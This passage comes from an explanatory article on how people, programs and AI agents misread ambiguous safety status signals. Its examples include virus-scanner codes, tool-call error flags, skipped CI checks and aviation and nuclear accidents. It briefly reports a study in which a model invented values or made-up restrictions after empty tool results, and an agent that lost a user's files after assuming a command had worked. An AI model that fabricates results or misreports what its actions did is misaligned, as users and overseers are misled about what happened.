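# Ambiguous safety status signals and how people, software and AI agents misread them

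## What a safety status signal says and how it can be misread

A status signal is any code, field, label, light or message from which a reader learns a system's state or verdict. A safety check, such as a virus scanner, content filter or cockpit warning system, reports its verdict through a status signal, and a person, an ordinary program or an AI agent reads the signal and decides whether to go ahead. Even when the check works correctly, that decision can be wrong because the reader mistook a "no" for a "yes", or mistook "not checked" for either one.

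A mail server might send every attachment to a virus scanner, which can find the file clean, find it infected, or fail to examine it, perhaps because it is an encrypted archive or too big. If the programmer who connected the two systems provided only two codes, "pass" and "stop", then unscannable files must get one of them. Out of 1,000 attachments, 950 might be clean, 20 infected and 30 unscannable, so those 30 would be coded as either "pass" or "stop".

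| Where the 30 unscannable files go | "Pass" | "Stop" | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the clean files | 980 | 20 | 30 files go out unexamined |
| With the infected files | 950 | 50 | 30 of the 50 stops have no virus finding behind them |
| Under a third code, "not scanned" | 950 | 20 | 30 files wait for a separate decision |

The harm from the first arrangement depends on what is in the 30 files. If they carry viruses at the same rate as the rest (20 in 970, about 2%), fewer than one infected file gets through on average. This assumption is optimistic, because anyone who wants to get a virus past a scanner has a reason to put it in an encrypted archive. The second arrangement lets fewer infected files through, but at the same 2% rate, a server that deletes everything coded "stop" would destroy about 29 harmless files.

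Real scanners can label a file that exceeds a size limit as either clean or infected. The manual page for ClamAV's command-line scanner, *clamscan(1)*, lists separate return codes for no virus found (0), a virus found (1) and errors (2). But the scanner also has default limits of 100 MB for a file and 400 MB for everything unpacked from it, and a note in openSUSE's *clamav-document-maxsize.patch* (2024) warns that a file over the limit is marked "OK". An administrator can switch on an alert for such files, which is off by default. The scanner then reports them as "FOUND", the word it uses for viruses, though the note adds that this "does not imply infection". The limits are useful because they stop hostile files from tying up the scanner, but the labels are misleading. NetApp's *Can the file support bypassing virus scan* describes a storage system that lets users open files above a size limit,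 2 GB by default, without scanning them, even where the administrator has made scanning mandatory.

### Blocks, failures and the two ways of getting them wrong

The scanner in this example is the producer, meaning the component that emits the status signal. The mail server is the consumer, meaning the person, program or agent that reads the signal and acts on it. A block is a safety check's decision that an action or output must not go ahead. A failure is an attempted operation that did not complete as intended, even though no safety check decided against it. Trying again often makes sense after a failure but usually doesn't after a block. A refusal is a block on a language model's answer, made by the model itself or by an accompanying classifier, a smaller program that sorts text into allowed and forbidden.

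A false pass happens when the consumer reads a block, a failure or an unknown result as success or permission. A false block happens when the consumer reads a success or a permission as a failure or a block. False blocks can also cause harm. For example, a program that sends a payment, loses the reply and concludes that the payment failed may well send it again. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) draws the same lesson from distributed systems, that an error response does not necessarily mean the operation failed.

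Neither term covers a scanner that examines an infected file and misses the virus. The scanner's verdict is wrong before it is encoded, so even a perfect signal would convey the wrong verdict.

### Agents, tool calls and error flags

A growing share of the consumers of status signals are language-model agents, which are systems that use a language model to choose actions as well as produce text. OECD's *What agentic AI is and does* defines an AI agent as a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on those surroundings partly on its own, using tools when a goal requires them. Because these actions can have real effects outside the conversation, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) asked for information on how to secure such systems.

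Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes a scheme in which the model writes a tool call, a structured request with an identifier, a tool name and inputs, for example `get_weather` with the location San Francisco. The surrounding program, not the model, runs the tool and sends back a tool result, which repeats the identifier and normally carries some content, such as "15 degrees". If the weather service is down, the program can put the error message in the content and set an error flag, `is_error`, to true. The model then has grounds to tell the user that it could not get the weather.

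Both the content and the flag are optional, so a tool result that holds only the identifier is well formed. The model has to interpret such a result, which may mean that the tool finished a job that has no output or that faulty connecting code dropped the output.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools, adds another layer. According to MCP's *Errors*, a tool that fails sends an ordinary successful reply containing `isError: true`, and the model receives the text and can try to recover. A protocol error, such as a malformed request for a document, goes to the program around the model and never reaches the model itself. So "success" can be true of the transport status (whether the message arrived and the receiver processed it) but false of the outcome status (whether the requested thing happened or was allowed).

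### Lost information and mismatched conventions

A small model covers all of these cases. Let *s* be the state that the signal is supposed to report, such as the scanner's verdict on a file. The producer encodes it as a message *e(s)*, and the consumer decodes the message into an action *d(e(s))*. Each state has a right action *a(s)*, such as releasing a clean file, deleting an infected one, or holding an unscannable one. A misreading is any case where *d(e(s)) ≠ a(s)*.

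Misreadings have two causes, and they need different repairs. One is lost information. Suppose two states *s₁* and *s₂* need different actions but share a message, so that *a(s₁) ≠ a(s₂)* and *e(s₁) = e(s₂)*. The consumer does the same thing both times, so it must be wrong at least once. Even a cleverer or better-trained consumer can only choose which mistake to make. For example, if the scanner files unscannable attachments under "pass", a server can hold everything with that code, but it will then hold 950 clean files to catch 30 doubtful ones. The repair has to come from the producer or from a second source of information, such as a postcondition check, which separately examines the real state of the world after an action.

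Heymann and Degani, in *On abstractions and simplifications in the design of human-automation interfaces*, state the corresponding condition for displays. They divide a machine's states into classes that the user must be able to tell apart for the task. A display and its manual are adequate only if all the states the machine could be in, given what the user has observed, belong to one class. Many states can therefore share a signal. ClamAV's code 1, for example, covers every virus in its database, which does no harm on a mail server that deletes them all. Heymann and Degani want the interface to be as succinct as correctness allows, which partly answers the worry that careful signalling requires endless codes. But the classes depend on the task, so a code that is good enough for the mail server may be useless to an analyst who needs to know which virus was found.

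The other cause is a mismatched convention, where the messages distinguish the states but the consumer decodes them by a different rule from the one the producer used. Many programming languages treat 0 as "false" and any other number as "true". If a programmer stored ClamAV's return code in a variable called `file_is_safe`, the program would hold back the 950 files with code 0 and release all the others, including infected ones. No information is lost, so a one-line change to the consumer fixes the problem.

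In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) audited 15 biological databases and resources that agents reach through a platform called ToolUniverse. They looked for silent failures, in which a call appears to succeed but returns insufficient information for the task, and nothing discloses the gap. In their example, an interface returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, and the agent then reports on "the records". Of the 91 failures they confirmed, 52 arose in the databases' programming interfaces and 25 in the wrappers, the code that connects those interfaces to the agent. At least 77 therefore began before the agent had anything to misinterpret. That proportion may overstate how common such faults are, because the search for candidates started from documentation and from inconsistencies between interfaces, where these faults are easier to find. Singh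 and colleagues warn against concluding that agents rarely misread.

Whether information is lost also depends on which part of the message the consumer can read. Mehan (2026), in *Can MCP Clients Decide What to Do After Failure?*, provoked 21 tool failures on ten MCP servers and coded what two kinds of reader could learn from each result. Software that reads only the typed fields (flags and numeric codes) could detect 18 of the failures but could not identify the specific cause of any. A reader of the accompanying prose could detect all 21 and identify the cause of 19. The three failures that could not be detected from the typed fields were what Mehan calls "success-shaped" errors, in which the text reports a failure but the flag does not. A conventional program effectively loses that information, while a language model can recover it but may misunderstand the prose. Neither reader could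 tell from any of the results whether it was safe to repeat the call unchanged. However, Mehan avoided timeouts and half-completed operations, where that question matters most.

The ambiguity takes several recurring forms:

- The meaning of a signal can depend on the machine's mode, so that the same number on a panel stands for an angle in one mode and a rate of descent in another.
- An indicator can show a command in place of a state, as when a lamp goes out because the order to close a valve has left the panel, while the valve is still open.
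- Silence can mean that all is well or that the alarm has no power.
- Two systems can use opposite polarity, the choice of which value means safe and which means unsafe.
- A consumer can overlook a qualifier, a field such as "test" or "do not perform" that changes or reverses the rest of the message.
- A reply can carry a success code for its delivery and a denial in its contents.
- Where nobody has defined what a missing or unfamiliar value means, the consumer falls back on some default, which may be no more than the last branch its programmer wrote.

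Mode-dependent meanings, command lamps and silence are mostly cases of lost information, while polarity and qualifiers are mostly cases of mismatched convention. The remaining forms can be either.

### Three hard cases

An agent looks up a patient's recorded allergies and gets an empty list. The operation succeeded if the search covered the whole record and found nothing, but it failed if the allergy database was offline and a wrapper turned the error into an empty list. Both cases produce the same message, so the information that distinguishes them is lost. Even a search that worked can count as a success or a failure, depending on the question. An empty result answers "Are there any allergies?" but not "What is the balance of this account?" The MCP documentation's example sets the error flag when a program asks for a note that does not exist. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev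 and colleagues, 2026) tested models on results with the status "ok", no data and in some cases the message "Query executed, no rows returned". It classed these as failures because every query in the test asked for an exact value. The state *s* therefore has to include what the consumer asked for. The missing error flag made a difference to the main model tested, Google's older Gemini 2.5 Flash. Under a prompt typical of deployed systems, the model asserted an unsupported value, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 8.1% of the 86 empty-result cases, and never did so when the tool returned an explicit error.

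A polite refusal in plain text is harder to interpret because its wording does not settle what happened. "I am not able to access account balances" sounds like a block. In one example from Sethi and colleagues, the tool does offer account balances but has returned a corrupted value, so the true state is a failure and the model has made up the restriction. A user who believes the message might ask for permission when the useful step is to report a broken service. If the tool never offered balances, the same sentence is true, but the case is neither a block nor a failure, and the right action is to look for another tool. The study's grading model also misjudged some refusals, marking them as invented when the tool really did lack the requested field. A human annotator checked ten of those verdicts and upheld none. A genuine refusal can be missed because it can arrive as ordinary text in a successful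 response, and a program that checks only the status will count it as an answer.

A status signal can also report success for a check that never ran. On GitHub, a site where programmers store and review code, a project can require automated checks to pass before anyone merges a change. GitHub's *Status checks* explains that a job skipped because of a condition reports "Success" and does not prevent merging, even if the check is required. But when GitHub skips the whole workflow, for instance because the change touched none of the listed files, the checks stay "Pending" and block the merge, according to GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks*. No test ran in either case. The result of a skipped check is unknown unless the reason for skipping shows that the test was unnecessary, and the skip itself is neither a failure nor a block. GitHub's records distinguish "skipped" from "success",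 but the merge rule accepts either, so a team that takes "required" to mean "must have run" is using a different convention from GitHub's. The "skipped" label also doesn't show why a job was skipped, and it covers jobs that did not run because an earlier job failed. GitHub warns that such a job may not block merging, in which case the earlier failure is treated as a pass.

CircleCI, a company that runs such checks, has changed its mind about how to report skipped jobs to GitHub. It had been reporting them as failures when it announced, in *Skipped Status Will Now Return Success*, that from April 2025 it would report them as successes to match GitHub's definition. It postponed that change after feedback from users. It later decided, in *Status Checks for Skipped Jobs in GitHub App Integration*, to send no status, so that nobody could get around a required check by skipping it. This works because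 GitHub blocks a merge while a required status is missing. A consumer that treated a missing status as approval would wrongly count the skipped job as a pass.

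## Mode confusion: one signal with several meanings

A mode is a system state that changes what an input or signal means. For example, some cordless phones answer a call as soon as the user lifts the handset from its cradle. Pressing the call button then hangs up, although the same button would answer the call if the handset had been lying on a table. *A Rigorous View of Mode Confusion* (Bredereke and Lankenau, 2002) uses this example to introduce mode confusion, which is annoying in a phone but dangerous in an aircraft.

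*Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993) follows the psychologist Donald Norman in using "mode error" to mean an action that suits one mode of a device but is taken when the device is in another. Mode confusion is the mistaken belief behind the action. *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) describes it as arising when a system is in a different mode from the one its operator assumes. Mode confusion can also lead to harm through inaction, because a pilot who misjudges the mode may fail to step in.

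The early research dealt with word processors and similar devices, which change mode only when the user does something. An autopilot can also change mode by itself, for instance on reaching a set altitude. Sarter and Woods therefore use "mode awareness" to mean the ability both to track what the automation is doing and to anticipate what it will do. A NASA paper, *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, traces mode problems to misidentifying the current mode, misunderstanding how the machine behaves in it, and failing to predict the next change. Nancy Leveson and her colleagues, whose work Rushby describes, keep a list of about 15 design features that make such errors more likely. One is the "indirect" transition, a mode change without an explicit command.

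Mode confusion differs from inattention and over-trust, though all three can cause the same crash. Suppose a panel shows the digits 33, which mean 3,300 feet per minute in one mode and 3.3 degrees in another. A pilot who never looks at the panel is inattentive. A pilot who knows the mode but doesn't check that the autopilot is holding the selected value trusts the autopilot too much. A pilot who reads the 33 but mistakes the rate for an angle is confused about the mode.

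Inattention can also cause mode confusion, as when a pilot misses a mode change. In a critique that Bredereke and Lankenau discuss, Hourizi and Johnson argue that this gap in perception is the real problem, and they doubt that removing mode confusion alone would prevent many crashes. Bredereke and Lankenau reply that they count a missed observation as one cause of mode confusion. Whichever label is right, misreading and inattention need different fixes, because a clearer number helps a pilot who misreads it but does little for one who isn't looking.

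### Airline pilots in a simulator

Sarter and Woods first collected pilots' reports of being surprised by their automation and observed pilots in training. They then had 20 airline pilots each fly a one-hour trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a Boeing 737-300 training simulator. Fourteen had flown the aircraft in service and averaged about 1,000 hours in computerised cockpits, and six were finishing their conversion training. An instructor played the other pilot and air traffic control, while an observer took notes and introduced failures.

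Fewer than six pilots had difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route, but more had trouble in unusual situations. Just before takeoff, the pilots had to say how they would abort it at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle drives the thrust levers to takeoff power, so a pilot who pulls them back must also disconnect the autothrottle or it will push them forward again. From 64 knots, the levers stay where the pilot puts them. Sixteen of the 20 pilots described pulling the levers back and braking but did not mention disconnecting the autothrottle. The other four gave the right answer at once, though one of them did not know why it was right.

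The pilots also had to explain how to leave the automatic approach mode, which they might need to do if a controller ordered a sudden turn to avoid another aircraft. Seven knew no way to do it, and another seven named at least one method that works and at least one that does not. When the simulated radio signal that guides the descent failed, its markings vanished from the main display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display.

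Experience helped with some tasks. Five of the six trainees entered a new target but forgot to activate the mode needed to reach it, nine times in all. Only two of the 14 experienced pilots did so, once each. But the groups differed greatly on only three of the scenario's tasks, which did not include the aborted takeoff. One participant said afterwards that they had been unaware of a gap in their knowledge.

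These proportions don't show how often pilots make errors on an ordinary flight, because the experimenters chose situations where they expected trouble. They also asked pilots about the aborted takeoff instead of having them perform it, and a pilot who forgets to mention a switch might still reach for it. Even so, errors this common among qualified volunteers are hard to blame on a few weak pilots. Sarter names poor feedback and inadequate mental models among the main contributors to mode errors in *Investigating Mode Errors on Automated Flight Decks*, a later review of twenty years of research.

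### The descent towards Strasbourg

On 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 of the French airline Air Inter flew into a mountain while approaching Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. According to *Airbus A320-111* by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, the autopilot panel had one small window for two ways of setting a descent. In flight path angle mode, the number was an angle in degrees, and in vertical speed mode, it was a rate in hundreds of feet per minute. A button switched between the two modes. A descent of 3.3 degrees appeared as "-3.3" and one of 3,300 feet per minute as "-33".

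The captain had mentioned an angle of 3.3 degrees when briefing the approach. The aircraft instead settled into a descent of 3,300 feet per minute, when about 800 would have been normal, according to the Commission of Investigation's *Facts established by the investigation* (1993).

Vertical speed equals ground speed multiplied by the tangent of the descent angle, so the two settings are easy to compare. One knot is about 101 feet per minute, so an aircraft flying at 140 knots, a plausible approach speed, covers about 14,180 feet per minute.

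| Window shows | Setting | Rate at 140 knots | Angle at 140 knots |
|---|---|---|---|
| -3.3 | Flight path angle | 14,180 × tan 3.3° ≈ 820 ft/min | 3.3° |
| -33 | Vertical speed | 3,300 ft/min | about 13° |

The real aircraft was flying faster, which made its path less steep. The Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) puts the final angle at about 11 degrees, which corresponds to roughly 168 knots over the ground. By its timings, the aircraft took 58 seconds to descend from 5,000 feet to the point where it hit the mountain, at 2,620 feet. At 800 feet per minute, it would have lost only about 770 feet in that time and would still have been above 4,200 feet.

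The window distinguished the modes by a decimal point and a label beside the number. But the label's letters were much smaller than the digits, and a pilot could read them only from directly in front. A pilot who took in only the digits could not tell the modes apart. The manufacturer's principle was that pilots should check every selection on the main flight display. That display named the active mode and drew a box around it for ten seconds after a change, but it did not show the selected angle or rate. Its guidance bars were centred because the autopilot was following the setting it had received, and pilots read centred bars as "correct".

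The investigators did not prove that the captain confused the modes. They considered it almost certain that the autopilot was in vertical speed mode, and kept three explanations of how 3,300 feet per minute came to be selected:

1. The captain forgot to change mode, or pressed the wrong button, and then entered 3.3 as an angle. The mode button also switched the steering between heading and track, so he may have put off pressing it while the controller was giving him headings.
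2. He meant to use vertical speed but mechanically entered the number from his briefing.
3. The button failed, or the electronics corrupted the value before it reached the autopilot.

In the FAA summary, human error of either kind is "quite probable" and a malfunction is "very improbable". Only the first kind of error is strictly mode confusion, because in the second the captain knows the mode but enters the wrong number for it. A malfunction was still conceivable, since a control unit of this type identified in September 1992 could show one value and send another. According to the Commission of Investigation's *Recommendations relating to the ergonomics of the aircraft-crew interface* (1993), however, this is very unlikely to have happened at Strasbourg. Within a month of the crash, French authorities warned airlines about confusing the two modes, but they did so as a precaution, so the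 warning is not further evidence of mode confusion.

### Searching for disagreements with a computer

Accidents and simulator sessions reveal only the mode confusions that happen to occur. Rushby describes a way to search for potential confusions systematically, using state machines. A state machine describes the states a system can be in and the events that move it from one to another. The analyst writes one for the automation and another for what an operator might plausibly believe about it. In a process called model checking, a program then runs both through every possible sequence of events and reports any after which they no longer match.

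Rushby's example comes from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew simulated missions. One captain, told to climb to 5,000 feet, set that altitude and so armed "altitude capture", which makes the autopilot level off there. On the way up, the autopilot switched itself into a levelling-off mode and disarmed capture. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the rate of climb, which cancelled the levelling-off mode. With capture already disarmed, nothing was left to stop the climb. "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," the captain said. He intervened, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

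To model this, Rushby needs two facts about the autopilot (its climb mode and whether capture is armed) and one about the pilot (whether he expects the aircraft to level off). The pilot should expect it exactly when capture is armed or the autopilot is already levelling off. A program called Murφ found a sequence that breaks this rule in 0.24 seconds:

| Event | Autopilot mode | Capture armed? | Pilot expects to level off? |
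|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Vertical speed | No | No |
| Pilot arms capture | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft nears the altitude | Levelling off | No | Yes |
| Pilot selects vertical speed | Vertical speed | No | Yes |

The pilot's simplified picture leaves out the levelling-off mode in the third row but still gives the right prediction. Its prediction is wrong only in the last row.

Leveson and Palmer had already found this problem by hand and proposed keeping capture armed until the aircraft reached its altitude. When Rushby added their fix to the model, Murφ found a new disagreement, because pressing the "altitude hold" button now disarmed capture without the pilot expecting it. After he reversed that part of the change, Murφ found another, because the aircraft might carry on levelling off after the pilot pressed the capture button a second time to cancel capture. Once the modelled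 autopilot ignored that second press, the search covered all seven reachable states and found no disagreement.

The method can also test displays. Rushby added a pilot who misremembers at random moments whether capture is armed, and Murφ reported numerous errors. He then added a light that shows whether capture is armed and had the pilot consult it before every action. With this change, no pilot action led to a disagreement.

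Rushby did not know whether his model matched the real autopilot, and he had to guess what the pilot believed. The method also does not account for overloaded attention, which the investigators thought important at Strasbourg. It can show that a display makes correct operation possible, but experiments are needed to find out whether a busy pilot will look at it.

Rushby's rule requires the pilot's expectation to match the machine exactly. Bredereke and Lankenau define mode confusion more precisely, allowing for a user who knows that the outcome is uncertain. They define a mode by what the system might do, or refuse to do, from now on. Two internal states count as the same mode if they differ in no way that matters for safety. Bredereke and Lankenau then compare the system, as the user perceives it, with the user's mental model. There is no mode confusion if the system never does anything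 that the model rules out and never refuses anything that the model guarantees. The mathematical name for this relation is failure refinement. A "failure" here is a sequence of events paired with a set of events that the system may then refuse, not a breakdown.

Refusals matter in the case study of a robotic wheelchair with obstacle sensors. The chair can sense a wall behind it that its user cannot see. If it then stops, a user who expected it to keep rolling backwards may mistake the deliberate stop for a breakdown.

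Bredereke and Lankenau also sort mode confusion by cause. The user may not perceive an event, may have wrong knowledge of the system, or may know the system well but leave out something important when simplifying that knowledge for the task at hand. An extra indicator can help when the user cannot perceive an event, and complete documentation can help when the user's knowledge is wrong. To address faulty simplification, they suggest explicitly marking the facts that matter for safety.

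### Operator error or bad design?

The case against the Strasbourg crew is strong. According to the Commission of Investigation, the co-pilot should have announced a mode change six times and never did. Neither pilot called out the height check at nine nautical miles from the radio beacon, where the aircraft was already about 550 feet too low. The vertical speed indicator was amber for about 40 seconds, and a conventional instrument showed the nose pointing unusually far down. A pilot with the wrong mode in mind therefore had several chances to notice its effect on the descent. The investigators found no major intrinsic fault in how the instruments presented the vertical path.

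US investigators also emphasised the crew's response when Atlas Air Flight 3591 crashed after its go-around mode, used for abandoning a landing, was inadvertently activated. AVweb's *NTSB Cites Pilot Performance In Atlas Air Crash* reports that they named the first officer's inappropriate response as the primary cause and the captain's poor monitoring as a contributing factor.

Those who blame the design can accept all of this. The Commission of Investigation acknowledged the crew's shortcomings, but expected lapses in cross-checking to recur however well crews were trained, and thought the design of the Airbus control made mix-ups more likely. Its report also mentions two similar incidents in which a ground proximity warning, an alarm for approaching terrain, alerted crews that they were not in the descent mode they thought. The simulator results also support blaming the design, since most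 of those pilots made mistakes about modes. *Perspectives on Human Error* objects more generally that the search for causes tends to stop once it reaches a person who made a mistake.

The ground proximity warning tests both positions. Air Inter had not fitted it to its A320s, after trials of early versions produced many false alarms. The Commission of Investigation calculated that it would have sounded about 18 seconds before impact, and that an average crew would have needed five or six seconds to react and about seven more to stop the descent. But the investigators thought a crew would have been extremely unlikely to respond to the real alarm if its charts warned of false ones on this approach and it had just heard two of them. A crew trained to pull up at every alarm, on a route planned to avoid false ones, would very probably have responded.

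*Mode Error in Supervisory Control* rejects the choice between human error and machine failure, because a mode error requires both a user who loses track of the mode and a machine that interprets the same input differently in different modes. This is right about causation but does not settle what to change. The criminal trial did not settle that either. FlightGlobal reports that the court acquitted Airbus's former chief engineer of charges over the aircraft's design, but the verdict concerned whether a designer had committed a crime, not whether another design would be safer.

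The case for changing the design is better if the aim is to prevent a repeat. Updated displays show a descent of 3,300 feet per minute as "-3300", which no longer looks like an angle of 3.3 degrees. This helps every crew, including tired ones and those new to the aircraft. It would not help if the electronics sent the autopilot a different number from the one displayed, so pilots still have to check what the aircraft is doing.

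### What carries over to software

A program that reads status signals also contains a model of the producer. Its programmer wrote that model, perhaps years ago, and it stays the same when the producer changes. Suppose a service returns the number 30 as a time limit, and a separate field gives the unit as seconds or minutes. A program that ignores the second field will misread the limit whenever the unit differs from the one its programmer assumed. It can't be distracted by a difficult turn, as the Strasbourg crew were, but it also has no general sense that something looks wrong, so it will detect an absurd result only if somebody wrote a check for it.

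All three of Bredereke and Lankenau's causes of mode confusion have counterparts in code. A program may never read the field that gives the mode, its programmer may have misunderstood the documentation, or it may treat two modes as the same when the difference matters for safety. All three mistakes are possible with approval scripts whose exit codes mean different things depending on which event triggered the script.

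A program can read the mode correctly and still send a command that is wrong by the time it arrives, because the mode has changed in between. This is similar to what happened to the captain who adjusted his climb a tenth of a second after the autopilot changed mode. Reading the mode more carefully does not prevent this error. One fix is to include in the command the mode it was meant for, so that the producer can reject it if the mode has changed.

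Model checking is in one respect easier when software, rather than a pilot, reads the signal, because an analyst can read the software's rules in its code instead of guessing at a mental model. The system that sends the signal may still cause the confusion. In *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking*, Byrnes and Sturton (2019) examined the specification of a system that a driver operates. They found 23 transitions that violated determinism, meaning that the specification allowed more than one outcome, and traced them to three major ambiguities. Two manufacturers could follow such a specification and build systems that behave differently, and a program written for one could then misread the other.

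Language-model agents can use a mode label or a prose explanation, as a pilot can, but they are harder to check than ordinary programs because nobody can reliably write out an agent's model of a tool as a short state machine. Developers can still model-check the tool against a plausible set of beliefs, as Rushby did for pilots, but they have to test a particular agent to find out what it does with an ambiguous signal.

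## Indicators that show a command, invalid data or nothing

The Strasbourg pilots could have read the number in their window correctly if they had known the mode. Other indicators mislead even people who know the mode, because they don't show what they appear to show. A lamp may show that a command was sent when the operator needs to know whether a valve has moved. An alarm may go silent because its sensors no longer give usable data, and a broken instrument may send a number that looks like a valid reading.

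### The relief-valve light at Three Mile Island

Shortly after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. The steam generators normally removed heat from the reactor's cooling water, which now became hotter and expanded. A relief valve opened as designed to let out the excess pressure. It should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open.

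Electric power opened the valve, and cutting the power was supposed to close it. The control panel light depended on the power, not on the valve's position. When the light showed that the power was off, the operators inferred that the valve had closed. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the light showed only that the signal to close had been sent.

| Power to the valve | Actual position | Light indicates | Action needed |
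|---|---|---|---|
| On | Open | Power on | None while the pressure is high |
| On | Stuck closed | Power on | Relieve the pressure another way |
| Off | Closed | Power off | None |
| Off | Stuck open | Power off | Shut the backup valve |

With the power off, the light looked the same whether the valve was closed or open, so the operators could not have worked out the valve's position by reading the light more carefully.

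The valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes, until the operators shut a backup valve on the same line. In the first 100 minutes, about 32,000 gallons of cooling water escaped, more than a third of the system's capacity. The operators had misread a gauge as showing that the system was too full, so they opened a pipe to drain some of the water and cut the emergency water supply from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Like the light, the gauge was misleading. It showed the water level in only one tank, which was rising because steam was forming in the reactor and pushing water into the tank. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, the core would have escaped damage if the operators had left the emergency supply alone, even with the relief valve stuck open.

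The operators had a second source of information about the valve, the temperature in the drain pipe below it. One of their emergency procedures treated 200°F there as a sign that the valve was open. But the operators were used to high readings, which they blamed on a slightly leaking valve. The shift supervisor remembered earlier readings of just over 200°F. He recalled seeing about 230°F during the accident and attributed it to heat left over from the valve's brief opening. Recorded data show that the pipe reached 285°F. The temperature could have served as a postcondition check, but the plant had run for so long with readings near the limit that a higher one no longer seemed alarming.

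The obvious fix is to sense the valve's position and show it beside the command. US regulations adopted after the accident call for such a direct indication. A panel with both signals can also raise an alarm if they still differ after the few seconds a valve takes to move. In software, too, a command can fail to have its intended result. Google's coding agent Gemini CLI, for example, lost a user's files after proceeding as if its command to create a folder had worked.

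### The stall warning on Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals had blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot had disconnected. The co-pilot at the controls then raised the nose too far, and the aircraft stalled.

A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when its angle to the oncoming air, called the angle of attack, is too steep. The pilot must lower the nose to recover. The A330's stall warning is a synthetic voice that repeats "stall", followed by a sound like a cricket. The warning began 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected and sounded for close to a minute. Then it stopped, although the aircraft was by then much deeper in the stall.

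The stall warning depends on small vanes that measure the angle of attack, which need enough airflow to give a reliable reading. If all three airspeed measurements fall below 60 knots, the aircraft's computers treat the vane readings as invalid and the warning cannot sound. The designers wanted to prevent spurious warnings, which is reasonable when the aircraft is taxiing or parked. In this stall, the angle of attack reached about 40 degrees and the measured airspeeds at times fell below the limit, even though the aircraft was falling fast. Silence could mean either that the wing was flying normally or that the computers had no valid angle-of-attack reading.

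This also reversed the feedback to the pilot. Lowering the nose could set off the warning by bringing the readings back into the valid range, and raising the nose could stop it. The warning returned ten times after its long silence began. At least twice, the co-pilot seems to have reacted by pulling the nose up, after which the measured speed dropped and the warning stopped.

Bad data had already cut the stall warning short once. The angle that triggers it depends on the aircraft's speed relative to the speed of sound, because a wing stalls at a smaller angle when it is flying fast. Seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the iced tubes gave speeds that were far too low, so the computers raised the threshold to about 10 degrees. The warning should have lasted about five seconds, but it sounded twice for less than a second each time, and the other pilot asked, "What is that?"

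It is less clear how much the later silence contributed to the crash. Neither co-pilot had mentioned the stall warning during the minute it sounded continuously. The captain returned from his rest at about the time it became intermittent. The investigators thought the on-off pattern made the situation much harder for him to analyse, but that it was probably too late to recover by then. The 60-knot rule therefore better explains why nobody diagnosed the stall than why the aircraft entered it.

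A better rule would take account of what happened before the data disappeared. If a valid stall warning is already sounding, losing the measurement is not evidence that the stall has ended. A European certification rule, as quoted in a pilots' forum discussion (Owain Glyndwr and DozyWannabe, 2012), takes this approach. It requires a stall warning to continue until the angle of attack has fallen back to roughly where the warning began. This would rule out a cut-off based on airspeed alone. It would not help if the data disappeared before any warning had started. The crew would then need a separate indication that stall warning is unavailable.

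Engineers often have a device send a regular "I am working" message, known as a heartbeat, so that silence reveals a fault. The heartbeat has to cover everything the alarm depends on. A heartbeat from the A330's warning computer would not have helped, because the computer was running normally and only its inputs were missing. Similarly, a heartbeat that only confirms a software check has started would not reveal that the program then skipped the test.

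### The height reading on Turkish Airlines 1951

Readers can notice when an indicator goes blank or quiet, but a wrong number doesn't show them that anything has failed. On 25 February 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 was approaching Amsterdam's Schiphol airport at about 1,950 feet when its left radio altimeter, which measures height by bouncing radio waves off the ground, read −8 feet. The Dutch Safety Board (2010) found that the autothrottle then reduced thrust as if the aircraft were in the final phase of its approach. The aircraft crashed short of the runway, killing nine people and injuring 120.

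Meanwhile, the autopilot kept the aircraft on its descent path by raising the nose to make up for the missing thrust, which slowed the aircraft, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. Air traffic control had brought the flight in high and close to the runway, so the crew had to descend steeply to reach the normal path. Low thrust is expected in a steep descent, which made the autothrottle's error harder to spot. The crew also neglected or dismissed signs that they should abandon the approach.

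The left altimeter's recorded readings were wrong from about 400 feet after take-off from Istanbul, and investigators could not determine whether any of the three pilots knew (SKYbrary, *B738, vicinity Amsterdam Netherlands, 2009*). Dekker (2009), in *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation*, treats the accident as an "automation surprise" and links it to pilots' training and "buggy mental models" of the automation. Better training might have helped the crew notice the falling thrust, but the autothrottle was already using the false height.

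A range check would probably not have rejected −8 feet. Manufacturers usually adjust a radio altimeter to read zero as the wheels touch down with the nose raised, so it can read a few feet below zero once the aircraft is level on the ground. The reading was plausible for a parked aircraft, but not for one in flight whose right radio altimeter and pressure altimeter were both reading correctly.

### The diagnostic pattern on Ariane 5

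The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up 39 seconds into its launch sequence on 4 June 1996. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996) traces the loss to two identical navigation units, one active and one on standby, which measured the rocket's position and movements. During a calculation that served no purpose after lift-off, their software tried to convert a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. The software came from Ariane 4, on which the number stayed within that limit, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast. Engineers had identified seven variables that could cause such an error and protected four of them. They left this one unprotected because they believed it had a large safety margin.

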